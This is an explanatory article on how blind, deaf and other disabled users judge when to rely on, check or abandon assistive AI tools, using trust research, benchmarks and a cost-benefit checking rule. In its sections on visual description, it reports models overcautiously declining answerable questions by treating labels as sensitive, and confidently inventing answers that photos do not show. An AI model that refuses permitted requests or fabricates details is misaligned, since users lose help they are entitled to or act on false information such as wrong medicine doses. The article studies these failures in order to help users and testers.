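# How Users of Assistive AI Judge When to Rely on It and When to Give It Up

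## Assistive AI, reliance and abandonment

Assistive AI is artificial intelligence that does, or helps a person do, things a disability makes hard, such as seeing, hearing, speaking or moving. Blind people use it to read printed labels, deaf people use it to follow conversations through captions, and people who cannot speak use it to compose speech more quickly. The tools make mistakes, and their users often have trouble noticing them. Each user has to judge when to act on what a tool produces, when to check it first, and when to stop using the tool.

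It can be hard to judge when to rely on AI to read a medicine label. In *Innovation for Access*, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) describe the experience of one of the 1,735 people surveyed in 2025 by the American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit. This person asked an AI tool for the directions on a package of medicine meant to be applied to the skin. The tool answered, "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The user caught the mistake because the medicine was not meant to be chewed, and resolved to confirm such directions with a human from then on.

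Some errors give users no warning. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 blind and low-vision people who used a description app for two weeks. The app got some medication dosages wrong, confusing 100 mg with 200 mg. Both are ordinary doses, so a listener who cannot see the label has no reason to doubt either one.

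It is unclear whether the user with the ointment should have stopped using the tool for medicines. It might read the next fifty labels correctly, and without it the user would have to find a sighted person each time, who would then also learn what the medicine is. But a user who keeps relying on the tool has to accept that it may someday give a wrong answer that sounds sensible.

### The main kinds of device

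Visual description tools turn camera images into spoken or written text. Two of the most popular are Seeing AI, from Microsoft, and Be My AI, part of the Be My Eyes app. These tools typically fail by stating a wrong detail fluently or by leaving out the detail that mattered. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland study of Be My AI, which found that it often gave lengthy answers instead of the specific information the user needed.

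Automatic captions turn speech into text on a screen. Accents, unusual voices, technical terms and background noise cause errors. One caption user in the American Foundation for the Blind survey saw the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony.

In hearing aids, AI picks out speech and reduces noise. *Inside the AI Engines Powering 2026's Premium Hearing Aids* (Hamilton-Basich, 2026) reports that all six major brands launched new AI platforms in 2026. Some leave the wearer in control, while others run all the time and choose the settings automatically; one analyses its surroundings 700 times a second. Such an aid can distort speech, let competing voices through, or suppress a sound the wearer wanted.

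Electronic travel aids detect obstacles or give directions through sound or vibration. They can fail by missing a hazard or warning of one that isn't there. *Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired* (2026) notes that most blind people who use one still carry a white cane or work with a guide dog. In *Harvard smartphone app guides the blind faster, with fewer collisions*, Azania (2026) reports that people who tested Mobilio, a phone app from Harvard, together with a cane arrived up to 13% faster than people with a cane and Google Maps, and had 41% fewer collisions indoors.

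Some powered wheelchairs and robotic arms use shared control, in which the user and the machine both influence the movement. The machine may steer around a door frame or finish a reach that the user began. It fails when it misjudges an obstacle or the user's intention, for example by stopping the chair short of a table the user wants to sit at.

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the devices and methods that supplement or replace speech. AI in AAC predicts what a user is typing and generates synthetic voices. A fluent prediction can still differ from what the user meant, and a synthetic voice can be a poor fit for the user. In the American Foundation for the Blind survey, about a fifth of the 27 AAC users felt that their synthetic voice did not represent them at all.

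These devices differ in whether they give the user time to decide. When a device reads a label aloud, the listener can accept or reject the reading, but a hearing aid or a steering controller acts before its user can judge the action. Reliance here therefore means either acting on a tool's output or letting the tool act.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The terms for good and bad reliance predate assistive AI products and come from research on pilots, ships' crews and factory operators whose work had been partly automated. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described how people deal with automation using four terms, including *use*, *misuse* and *disuse*. *Use* means that the person in charge voluntarily switches automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring the machine or to make poor decisions based on its output. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of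 automation.

Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which designers make more likely when they ignore how rare the hazard is. Suppose a cane has a sensor that warns of branches and signs at head height, and one stretch of pavement in a hundred has such an obstacle. Suppose also that the sensor catches 95% of the obstacles but sounds on 5% of the clear stretches. Over 10,000 stretches, the user gets 95 true warnings and 495 false ones. About five warnings in six are false, even though the maker could fairly describe the sensor as 95% accurate. A user who learns to ignore the sensor will also ignore the true warnings.

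The fourth word, *abuse*, refers to designers and managers automating a function without due regard for how that affects human performance. For example, an organiser might replace human captioners with automatic captions to save money, without asking whether deaf participants can still follow. The participants may then over-rely on the captions or give up on them, but the organiser made the earlier mistake.

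### Trust, and how well it fits the tool

Trust partly explains why people misuse one machine and neglect another. Researchers still use the account in Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance, in contrast, is a behaviour. Beliefs about a tool shape trust, which shapes the intention to use the tool, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow.

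Trust and reliance can easily differ in assistive use. A blind person alone at home may distrust an app but use it anyway because they need to read their post that day. In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, participants rated the app as trustworthy but were less likely to hold a conversation with it in public, where others might overhear their questions. Predicting behaviour from a survey of trust would give the wrong answer in both cases.

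Lee and See distinguish several aspects of how well trust fits a tool. One is *calibration*, the match between a user's trust and the tool's capability. They call trust that exceeds the tool's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. A user has calibrated trust in an app if they expect it to read food packets correctly nine times in ten and it does.

*Resolution* is how finely a user's trust follows differences in a system's capability. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model identified 98% of products in clean photographs and 75% in photographs with flaws such as blur or bad framing. A user who took equal numbers of clean and flawed photographs, and was about 86% confident in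 every answer, would be almost perfectly calibrated on average. But that confidence would be nearly useless, because it would be too low for the clean photographs and much too high for the flawed ones. With better resolution, the user's confidence would drop when a photograph was poor, but this requires some way of knowing that it is poor. Many of the 86 blind and low-vision people whom Garg and colleagues surveyed found taking a good photograph the hardest part of the process.

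*Specificity* is the degree to which a person's trust is tied to a particular part of a tool or to a particular moment. Functional specificity concerns the parts. In the diary study, the app's first descriptions of a photograph scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, but when users asked follow-up questions about text or graphics, 34.6% of the replies contained at least one invention. The app used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since superseded, so these figures are dated. It is still a mistake to trust an app with dosages because it describes the living room well.

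Temporal specificity is the degree to which a user's trust changes from moment to moment as the aid's capability changes. Folkeard, Ashkanichenarlogh and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deep Neural Network Implementation on Speech Recognition*, tested a hearing aid with neural-network noise reduction on 20 experienced wearers. The network was more effective against steady noise than against a babble of other voices. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, Sonova, which had no obvious interest in finding that limit. A wearer whose trust has high temporal specificity would expect less of the aid after leaving a humming train for a crowded restaurant.

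It is hard to measure whether users' trust matches an app's capability, because the two do not share a scale. Participants in the diary study rated the app 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness, while 22.2% of its answers to their questions were wrong. This may be overtrust, but nobody can say what error rate a score of 3.76 should correspond to. Recent work therefore tends to measure behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which applies the same ideas to lawyers, measures it by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both rates are necessary because someone who believes everything scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

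A blind person using an app to read a label, though, may be unable to catch every wrong answer, and it would be odd to call each undetected error a failure of judgement. A more useful standard is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a tool when, and only when, it is reliable enough for the purpose. Overreliance is relying on a tool when its errors make that a bad choice, and underreliance is refusing or ignoring it when it would have helped. By this standard, a person who lets an app sort tins of soup and one evening opens the wrong tin has not over-relied on it. The same app might be a bad choice for identifying medication, even with the same error rate.

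### Why assistive use is a special case

A pilot who doubts the autopilot can check the other instruments and take the controls. Research on automation developed around people who could check and take over in this way, and its definitions assume that they can. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), for instance, treats misuse and disuse as wrong choices between an automated means and a manual or simpler one.

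Users of assistive AI often can't check its output, because the tool replaces the sight or hearing they would need to notice a mistake. The loss of that sense is seldom total. Many people with low vision can read large print, and hearing-aid wearers hear most of a conversation, though not the sounds the aid has removed. Background knowledge also helps. One interviewee in *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a wrong measurement because they already knew the subject, although the system had given no sign of uncertainty. Without such knowledge, people rely on assumptions about what an app would do. A participant in *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of blind people asking an AI about images, trusted the text on packages because "the app would not invent information".

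Users may draw the wrong conclusion even from a mistake they notice. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research showing that blind users who get a wrong answer in a low-stakes task often blame their own photograph rather than the model, and their trust in the model then doesn't change.

Users of assistive AI may also have a much worse alternative than a pilot's manual controls, or none at all. A blind person who is home alone and rejects an app's reading of a letter has no one else to read it. This can justify relying on a less accurate tool, since an answer that is right most of the time can be far better than none. But an error may be worse than no answer, such as when a wrong dose does more harm than one delayed until tomorrow. Human help, where available, can compromise privacy, and more than half of the people Garg and colleagues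 surveyed stressed using only AI when personal privacy mattered most. In mobility, by contrast, someone who switches off a travel app still has the cane.

With frequent use, even a small error rate produces many errors. About half of the blind and low-vision people who used visual description in the American Foundation for the Blind survey did so at least once a day. At the 98% accuracy that Garg and colleagues measured, a person who asked about five products a day, and always managed a clean photograph, would still hear some 36 wrong answers a year. Daily users do come to know a tool's common mistakes, but they learn only from the errors they find out about, and they experience the ones they miss as successes.

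### Giving a tool up

Abandonment is lasting non-use of a device that a person has obtained, though studies define its limits differently. *From abandonment to adoption* (Barak Ventura, Hamilton-Fletcher and Rizzo, 2026) also counts replacement by a qualitatively different type of device, so a blind person who replaces a magnifier with a phone app has abandoned the magnifier, even if they are happy with the change. Published rates range from 17% to 78% depending on the device and the study. Almost none of that evidence concerns AI, and Barak Ventura and colleagues describe current claims about why people abandon AI tools as hypotheses that still need direct tests.

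Abandonment is easy to confuse with disuse, which means not using a tool that would have helped. Abandonment means only that someone stopped using a tool or one of its functions, and it may be good or bad. Giving up a tool that is not reliable enough for the purpose is the calibrated choice, so a researcher who counts every abandoned device as a failure of the user or the training will mistake some good decisions for failures. The person with the ointment gave up one function, reading medicine directions without a human check, after clear evidence that it could fail badly.

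Other people stop on much less evidence. Liu and colleagues cite a survey in which some visually impaired respondents said that if a navigation aid made an error, they would put it away without deciding whether it was at fault. They could be giving up a dangerous device or a good one that gave a single bad signal. Some people stop because the maker discontinues the product, as Microsoft did with Soundscape, an app that announced nearby streets and landmarks to blind walkers, despite strong support from its users.

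## Testing what a device can do against what is claimed for it

To judge whether a device is worth keeping after an error, a user needs to estimate how often it goes wrong where they use it. The maker's claim is the usual starting point, but it tends to describe the device at its best. Getting from that claim to a usable estimate requires writing down exactly what the maker claims, finding out the conditions in which the maker tested the device, testing it in the user's own conditions, and converting the error rate into errors per day.

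### Turning a claim into errors per day

The exact wording of a claim matters because it determines what counts as an error. Suppose a maker advertises an app that reads text with 98% accuracy. If that means 98% of words, and the mistakes fall at random, the app will read a 40-word medicine label without a mistake only about 45% of the time (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). If it means 98% of whole labels, the app is far more reliable. The tester also needs to know how the maker counted refusals, because an app that declines every hard question can score very well on the ones it answers.

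Test results can depend heavily on the test conditions. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an older test of Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable camera that reads text aloud. The tools identified 100% of the words on flat print such as magazines, but only 13% of those on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. A maker could truthfully quote the 100% figure and still mislead people who want the device for reading pill bottles.

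The tester then tries the device on things where someone can check its answers. For a label-reading app, that could be twenty packets from the user's own cupboard. The user would photograph them in the usual light, and a sighted friend would write down what each packet says. Results from bad photographs should be counted, because the user will also take bad photographs in everyday use.

Testing an app on twenty packets can reveal that it is poor, but a perfect score doesn't prove that it is good. An app with 95% accuracy would read all twenty correctly 36% of the time. A tester needs about sixty correct readings in a row to reasonably rule out an accuracy of 95% or lower, because an app that poor would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

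The last step is to calculate how often the device is likely to be wrong. If it gives *n* answers a day and each is right with probability *p*, the user can expect *n*(1 − *p*) errors a day, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − *p*^*n*. At ten answers a day, that chance is about 40% with 95% accuracy and about 10% with 99% accuracy.

| Accuracy | Expected errors in a week, at ten answers a day | Chance of at least one error on a given day |
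|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7 | 10% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 7 | 65% |
| 75% | 17.5 | 94% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. In a dim kitchen or with a shiny tin, the device can give several wrong answers in a row. The weekly total then stays the same, but the errors fall on fewer days.

### The accessiBe case

Sometimes the wording of a claim is enough to raise doubt. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, announced a case against accessiBe, the seller of accessWidget, an AI plug-in meant to make websites accessible to disabled people. The company had claimed that the plug-in could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a comprehensive set of technical criteria. It made the claim on its own website, on social media, and in articles on other sites that looked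 like impartial reviews.

The FTC alleged that accessWidget did not make all its users' websites compliant, and that accessiBe had failed to disclose its connections to the supposedly objective reviewers. The company settled for $1 million, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order in April 2025. According to the FTC, the order bars accessiBe from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make or keep any website compliant, and from presenting reviews as independent when they are not.

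A claim about "any website" is easy to test, since one failing site refutes it. But the buyers were website owners, and an owner who can see the screen and use a mouse may not notice that the plug-in doesn't work. To test the claim, an owner would have needed disabled people to try the site. The product let down disabled visitors, who had not chosen it and could not return it. The FTC may use the $1 million for refunds, but those would go to the website owners who paid for the plug-in.

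The FTC has since narrowed its approach to AI. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the agency now avoids restricting AI tools merely because someone might misuse them, but still pursues companies that make false claims about what their AI can do. For example, Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and allegedly told ordinary users that it had built the tool on a broad range of material, when it had trained the underlying model mainly to classify academic writing. In effect, the FTC objected that good test results on essays do not support a claim about blog posts.

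### What AI does in a hearing aid

The label "AI" on a hearing aid usually refers to a deep neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Developers typically mix clean recordings of speech with recorded noise and adjust the network until it can recover the speech. In Mayo Clinic's *Reimagining the power of hearing aids* (2025), Courtney Luffler, an audiologist there, says that manufacturers use millions of sound samples. This training happens before the hearing aid is sold, and Luffler adds that no hearing aid has "true AI" that learns the behaviour and surroundings of the person wearing it.

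The hearing aid's chip cuts incoming sound into very short slices and splits each slice into frequency bands. The network estimates how much of each band is speech and how much is noise. The aid turns down the bands where noise dominates, puts the bands back together, and amplifies the result to suit the wearer's hearing loss. A soft consonant that resembles hiss can disappear along with the noise.

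Hearing aids differ in how much they rely on a neural network. By default, the aid from the US manufacturer Starkey uses machine learning to sort the surroundings into one of seven types, such as a restaurant or a crowd, and applies suitable settings. When the wearer switches on a feature called Edge Mode, the aid samples the sound around it at that moment and applies more aggressive settings, using a neural network to help guide the noise reduction.

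### What tests of AI hearing aids have measured

*Effectiveness of deep neural networks in hearing aids for improving signal-to-noise ratio* (Fitzgerald, Athreya and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Starkey's Edge Mode at Stanford University. Starkey funded the research with a grant, supplied equipment, and employed three of the authors.

The researchers first tested the hearing aid on a mannequin in a ring of eight loudspeakers, with the noise 3 decibels (dB) louder than the speech. Edge Mode improved the ratio of speech to noise by up to 13 dB compared with the same aid with its noise reduction switched off and its microphones picking up sound from all around. The default program already gave more than 7 dB in difficult settings, so the wearer would have had a good part of the 13 dB without Edge Mode. The mannequin also wore sealed ear tips, and the benefit varies with how the aid fits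 the ear.

The gains in people were much smaller. Twenty people with hearing loss, with an average age of 77, wore the aids for four weeks and then took four listening tests with Edge Mode on and off. On two of the tests, they could understand half the words with the noise about 1 dB louder, relative to the speech, when Edge Mode was on. They improved by about 10% on another test, which used single words in a babble of voices. They did not improve on the last test, which used nonsense syllables in steady noise with the same frequency profile as speech.

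Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect that Starkey's engineers trained the network mainly on babble. *The Effect of Deep Neural Network Implementation on Speech Recognition*, the study that Sonova employees co-wrote, found the opposite pattern in another aid, which worked better in steady noise than in babble. The studies used different speech tests, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a buyer who knows only that an aid uses AI doesn't know which kind of noise it will help with.

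The Stanford study also followed its participants through daily life, and that evidence is more favourable to Starkey. Participants wore the aids for at least four hours a day, switched on Edge Mode at least twice a day, and answered questions about it on their phones. On about 30% of those occasions, the aid played its usual signal but changed nothing, without participants knowing. After the researchers allowed for these dummy trials, participants still reported that Edge Mode made speech easier to understand and listening less effortful, and they preferred it in noisy places. Older noise reduction mostly made listening more comfortable and did little to help people understand speech, so even 1 dB is progress. But the study compared two programs in the same aid, so it doesn't show whether someone with a good conventional aid should replace it.

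There is less independent evidence. National Acoustic Laboratories' *AirPods Pro 2 Hearing aid Feature Testing* reports on Apple's earbuds, which include software for people with mild to moderate hearing loss. The Australian laboratory describes its work as independent and names no funder. It found that the earbuds amplified the middle frequencies, which matter most for speech, about as much as a hearing-aid prescription would recommend. They amplified low sounds more than recommended and could not amplify loud sounds enough for some people with greater hearing loss. An optional feature that focuses on sounds in front of the listener made speech clearer in noise, but less so than advanced conventional hearing aids do. These were laboratory measurements, and the laboratory is still studying how people use the earbuds in daily life.

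The Mayo Clinic may soon join hearing-aid companies in research on whether AI significantly improves people's understanding of speech in noise. The companies' interest in such a study suggests that they consider the question open. Meanwhile, a wearer can use the Stanford method after the two or three weeks it takes to get used to a new aid. In a noisy café, a companion can use the phone app to switch the AI program on or off without revealing which. The wearer can then check whether they can tell when it is on and whether it helps them follow the conversation.

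### Visual description on blind people's own photographs

Tests of visual description tools have a similar gap between the laboratory and daily life. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, and colleagues examined the standard tests of image-reading models. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports that sighted people had taken most of the images, which had a clear subject and an obvious answer. Blind people's photographs are often blurred, tilted or badly framed.

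Søgaard's group therefore surveyed visually impaired people about what they needed and built tests around their answers. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) ran these tests on freely available models, including Meta's Llama 3.2, in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*. One test used VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. The models answered between 40% and 76% of those questions correctly. They also recognised everyday objects much more often than the equipment that blind people use.

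The product test by Garg and colleagues, which also drew on VizWiz, shows most clearly how much of this is due to the photographs. The accuracy of its best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fell from 98.5% on clean photographs to 74.9% on flawed ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by a similar amount, but two openly available models fell much further, Llama 3.2 90B from 86.1% to 44.1% and Molmo 72B from 86.8% to 36.1%. People can run open models on their own computers, but someone who chose one to keep their photographs private would have got less accurate results.

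Going by GPT-4.1's scores, a person who asks about ten products a day has a 14% chance of at least one failure that day if the photographs are clean, and a 94% chance if they are flawed. Some of those failures are omissions, because Garg and colleagues marked a caption wrong if it left out the brand or variety. But they had also discarded photographs that most people could not make out, so a user who counts every photograph could get a score lower than the 74.9% reported for flawed ones.

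Makers can fairly claim rapid progress. In an early diary study that used one of Microsoft's older captioning models, only 32% of descriptions matched how a person would describe the scene. In a later study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first, 91.8% of GPT-4o's first descriptions contained no false detail. The two studies scored accuracy differently, but that can't explain all of such a large improvement. Some old weaknesses have also faded. Curved labels, which Seeing AI and OrCam couldn't handle, made almost no difference to how often GPT-4.1 identified a product.

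OpenAI and Google have since replaced these models, but newer ones still do badly on some tasks. *Learning to Read Braille* (Jangra, Gawane and colleagues, 2026) tested current systems on 259 real photographs of Braille. A tool that transcribes Braille could help a sighted teacher or relative who cannot read it. On the 215 photographs of simple, letter-by-letter Braille, GPT-6.1 Sol transcribed 54% perfectly, compared with 11% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less than 3% each for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. Because results can change this much between versions, users should repeat their own tests after a major update.

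Tools improved accuracy further. Claude Opus 5.5 got 88% right using a program that let it crop and enlarge the image, but each photograph took about three minutes and cost roughly half a dollar. It got 41% on the contracted Braille found in most books and signs.

Jangra and colleagues also show that testing a model on artificial images can greatly overstate how well it reads real ones. They trained a small model on computer-generated Braille images from an earlier project. It transcribed 96% of new images of the same kind perfectly, but only 3% of the real photographs of simple Braille. When they trained the same model on more varied artificial images, with realistic dots, shadows and paper, it transcribed 87% of the real photographs perfectly.

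### Answering when the picture does not show

A tool can also fail by answering a question when the photograph doesn't show the answer. Karamolegkou and colleagues included questions whose answers were not in the videos, and the models handled these correctly only 8% to 18% of the time. Søgaard told Hildebrandt that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers".

*OneScene-Bench* (2026) asked four open models 1,300 questions about images without supplying any image. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of the 300 questions about where things were, but only 21 of the 700 counting questions.

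A tool that refuses more often is not necessarily better. In the diary study, GPT-4o declined 10.8% of the questions that were answerable from the photograph, often because it treated a letter or label as sensitive. When the text was unreadable, it tended to give a confident answer anyway. So a fair test has to measure both how many of the unanswerable questions a model declines and how many of its refusals are justified. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) measured both on questions about the position of objects, some of them partly hidden. No model it tested scored above 55% on both measures.

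Published tests may even overstate the models' abilities. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) points out that many of these tests offer "unanswerable" as one of the choices. A model that picks it from a list might not give that answer when a blind person just asks what the label says.

Newer commercial models fairly often answer that they cannot tell. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) looked at questions that a model got right from enlarged pieces of a photograph but not from the whole, which suggests that the whole photograph had lost the detail. Claude Haiku and Sonnet and Gemini Flash-Lite and Flash answered that they could not tell in about half of these cases and gave wrong answers in the rest. The Gemini models gave all of their wrong answers with high confidence, while the Claude models gave most of theirs with low confidence. The questions were multiple-choice, which encourages guessing.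 When asked to read printed codes that were too small, the Gemini models were confident much less often.

*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own accuracy with their results. Most of the open models predicted a larger drop in accuracy from blur than actually occurred. They underestimated the effect of crowded scenes, and 22 of 27 predicted nearly the same accuracy for more than 20 objects as for one to three. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted their own weaknesses much better, but a direct test is still safer. A tester can photograph the blank side of a medicine box and ask for the dose. If the app gives one, it has made up information missing from the photo, a fault that an accuracy score would not have shown.

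### Launch demonstrations and safety warnings

Companies often demonstrate a product on tasks they warn users against, or on similar ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it released a film made with Be My Eyes in which a blind man in London used the model to find out when a taxi was coming and hail it. Months earlier, OpenAI's safety report on a previous vision model had noted that Be My Eyes warned people not to rely on its AI to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street. Hailing a taxi is not crossing a street, so the film does not strictly contradict the warning. But it shows only that the model can succeed beside moving traffic, not how often it would fail.

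Warnings of this kind seem to have a limited effect. More than 45% of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label, although several tools warn against it. About 37% said the same about checking for allergens. In the diary study, participants used the app to identify medicines and confirm dosages even though the researchers had told them not to base any critical decision solely on it. They may have checked the answers elsewhere, so they did not necessarily ignore the advice.

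Such warnings treat all medicine labels alike. A user who has heard an app read dozens of labels correctly has reason to think the warning is too cautious, and cannot learn from it that a curved bottle or a blurred photograph is riskier than a flat box in good light. A warning that gave error rates for each of these conditions would be more useful, and the tests described above show that a company could measure them.

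In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. As DiResta explains, the FTC accepts that AI makes mistakes, and a wrong answer does not by itself break the law, but a company may be deceiving its customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong answers are. Under the proposal, a company that relies on a disclosure to correct what customers expect of its AI must make the disclosure prominent enough to change their expectations, and cannot bury it in the terms of service.

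## Deciding which outputs are worth checking

Whether an answer is worth checking depends on how often the tool is wrong, how much harm an error would do, how much effort a check takes, and how many errors the check would catch. A user who checked every answer would lose much of the time the tool saves, but without any checks they might eventually act on a serious mistake.

### The checking rule

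Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, and *C* the extra cost of acting on a wrong answer instead of catching it in time. Let *V* be the cost of a check and *d* the share of errors it catches. On average, a check saves *p* × *d* × *C*, so it pays when that product is greater than *V*. In other words, it pays when *p* is above a threshold:

p\* = V / (d × C)

This threshold defines overreliance and underreliance more exactly. A user over-relies if they believe *p* is below the threshold when it is above it, and so skip a check worth making. A user under-relies if they make the opposite mistake, and so waste effort on checks or refuse a good answer.

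The following examples use illustrative figures and measure all trouble in minutes. Suppose a blind cook asks an app which tin is the soup. Opening the wrong tin causes 2 minutes of trouble. Scanning the barcode takes 1 minute and catches every error. The threshold is 1 / (1 × 2), or 50%, so the cook should scan only if the app is wrong more than half the time.

For a medicine label, a wrong dose might cost 10,000 minutes, or about a week, of illness and appointments. If the app misreads 1% of labels, both of these checks pay:

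| Check | Cost (V) | Share of errors caught (d) | Average saving | Net value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a sighted person | 10 | 0.95 | 95 | 85 | 0.11% |
| Taking a second photograph | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 49 | 0.02% |

The call is worth more than the photograph, although it takes ten times as long, because it misses far fewer errors. The photograph is the better choice only if the app misreads fewer than 0.2% of labels. Doing both is worth 86.5 minutes if the two checks miss errors independently, so the photograph adds little for someone who will call anyway. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a formal model of workers who hand tasks to AI, similarly assumes that early checks catch the obvious errors and that deeper checks take more and more effort.

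A check can be worth doing and still leave too much risk. After a second photograph, the remaining errors still cause 50 minutes of trouble on average. If nobody is available to call, and delaying the dose until morning would cause only 30 minutes of trouble, the user should wait.

Suppose the user underestimates *p*, perhaps after hearing many correct readings. The true error rate is still 1%, and the user picks the one check that seems worth the most.

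| Error rate the user believes | What the user does | Average loss per label from the misjudgement |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2% | Calls a sighted person | 0 minutes |
| 0.02% to 0.2% | Takes a second photograph | 36 minutes |
| Below 0.02% | Checks nothing | 85 minutes |

A moderate mistake about the error rate *p* does no harm here. Someone who believes it is 0.3% when it is really 1% still calls to check, but someone who believes it is 0.01% checks nothing, and may not discover the mistake for a long time because 99 labels in 100 are correct.

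### Whether people weigh the cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people accept fewer wrong answers from an AI when checking them takes less effort. In five online studies, 731 crowdworkers had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

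Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze and could check whether it went through a wall. Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were laborious to solve unaided, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion.

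In a study of 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. Highlighting had a larger estimated effect than the bonus (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the statistical models, which does not convert directly into percentages). In the last study, participants could give up part of a 100-credit payment to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for highlighting in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

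The mazes suited the theory well because the highlighted route always exposed the AI's mistakes, which real explanations often don't. Vasconcelos and colleagues also report that they began two earlier studies, using questions about Wikipedia passages, and stopped them early when no large effect appeared. They suspect that people could skim the passages so easily that highlighting saved them little effort.

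Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found almost the reverse. They asked 200 people to identify professions from short biographies with the help of an AI, and about half of the participants saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. Highlighting reduced agreement with wrong answers on easy biographies but not on hard ones. "Hard" means different things in the two studies. A large maze takes effort, but anyone can confirm the solution, whereas an ambiguous biography may fit two professions equally well however long someone studies it. In terms of the rule, highlighting a route lowers *V*, but highlighting words in an ambiguous biography does little to raise *d*. A blind person listening to an app explain how it read a label has a similar problem, because they cannot compare the explanation with the label.

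Written explanations may do harm. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, the AI's written reasoning increased overreliance, while highlighting had no significant effect.

The evidence on stakes also conflicts. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of block-shaped creatures, with help from an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group expected a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The other expected £4.50 and read that it was life-threatening. The high-stakes group took longer but accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses. Johnson suggests that participants struggled to confirm their own judgements and deferred to the AI under pressure.

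That result does not refute the rule, because Johnson set the stakes for the whole task, so participants had no reason to check one diagnosis more carefully than another. Both groups also gave the diagnoses a median importance of 5 out of 5, so the higher-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often and withheld judgement more often. This suggests that stakes can make people more cautious, though caution helps only if they have a check that works.

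### Why accepting errors can be rational

These experiments mostly count accepting a wrong answer as overreliance, but some of those acceptances were good decisions under the checking rule, even though the answer turned out to be wrong.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a model of someone who can either accept an AI's answer or work it out alone. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ the effort of working it out, and γ + β the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. A rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

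P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a person would be right 95% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and working out the answer alone takes the person 5 minutes. If being right instead of wrong is worth 60 minutes, the AI needs to be right about 87% of the time to be worth relying on, so the person should accept its answer even though they would be more accurate alone. If being right is worth 200 minutes, the threshold rises to 92.5%, and the person should do the work themselves.

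Holstein and colleagues still call the first choice overreliance, but they blame the incentives rather than the person. They had 180 people classify distorted photographs and offered a bonus for correct independent answers. Paying the bonus only where the AI was unsure reduced overreliance and improved the results. When the bonus applied to every photograph, some people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that people may have accepted outputs quickly in its 15-minute tasks to manage their time.

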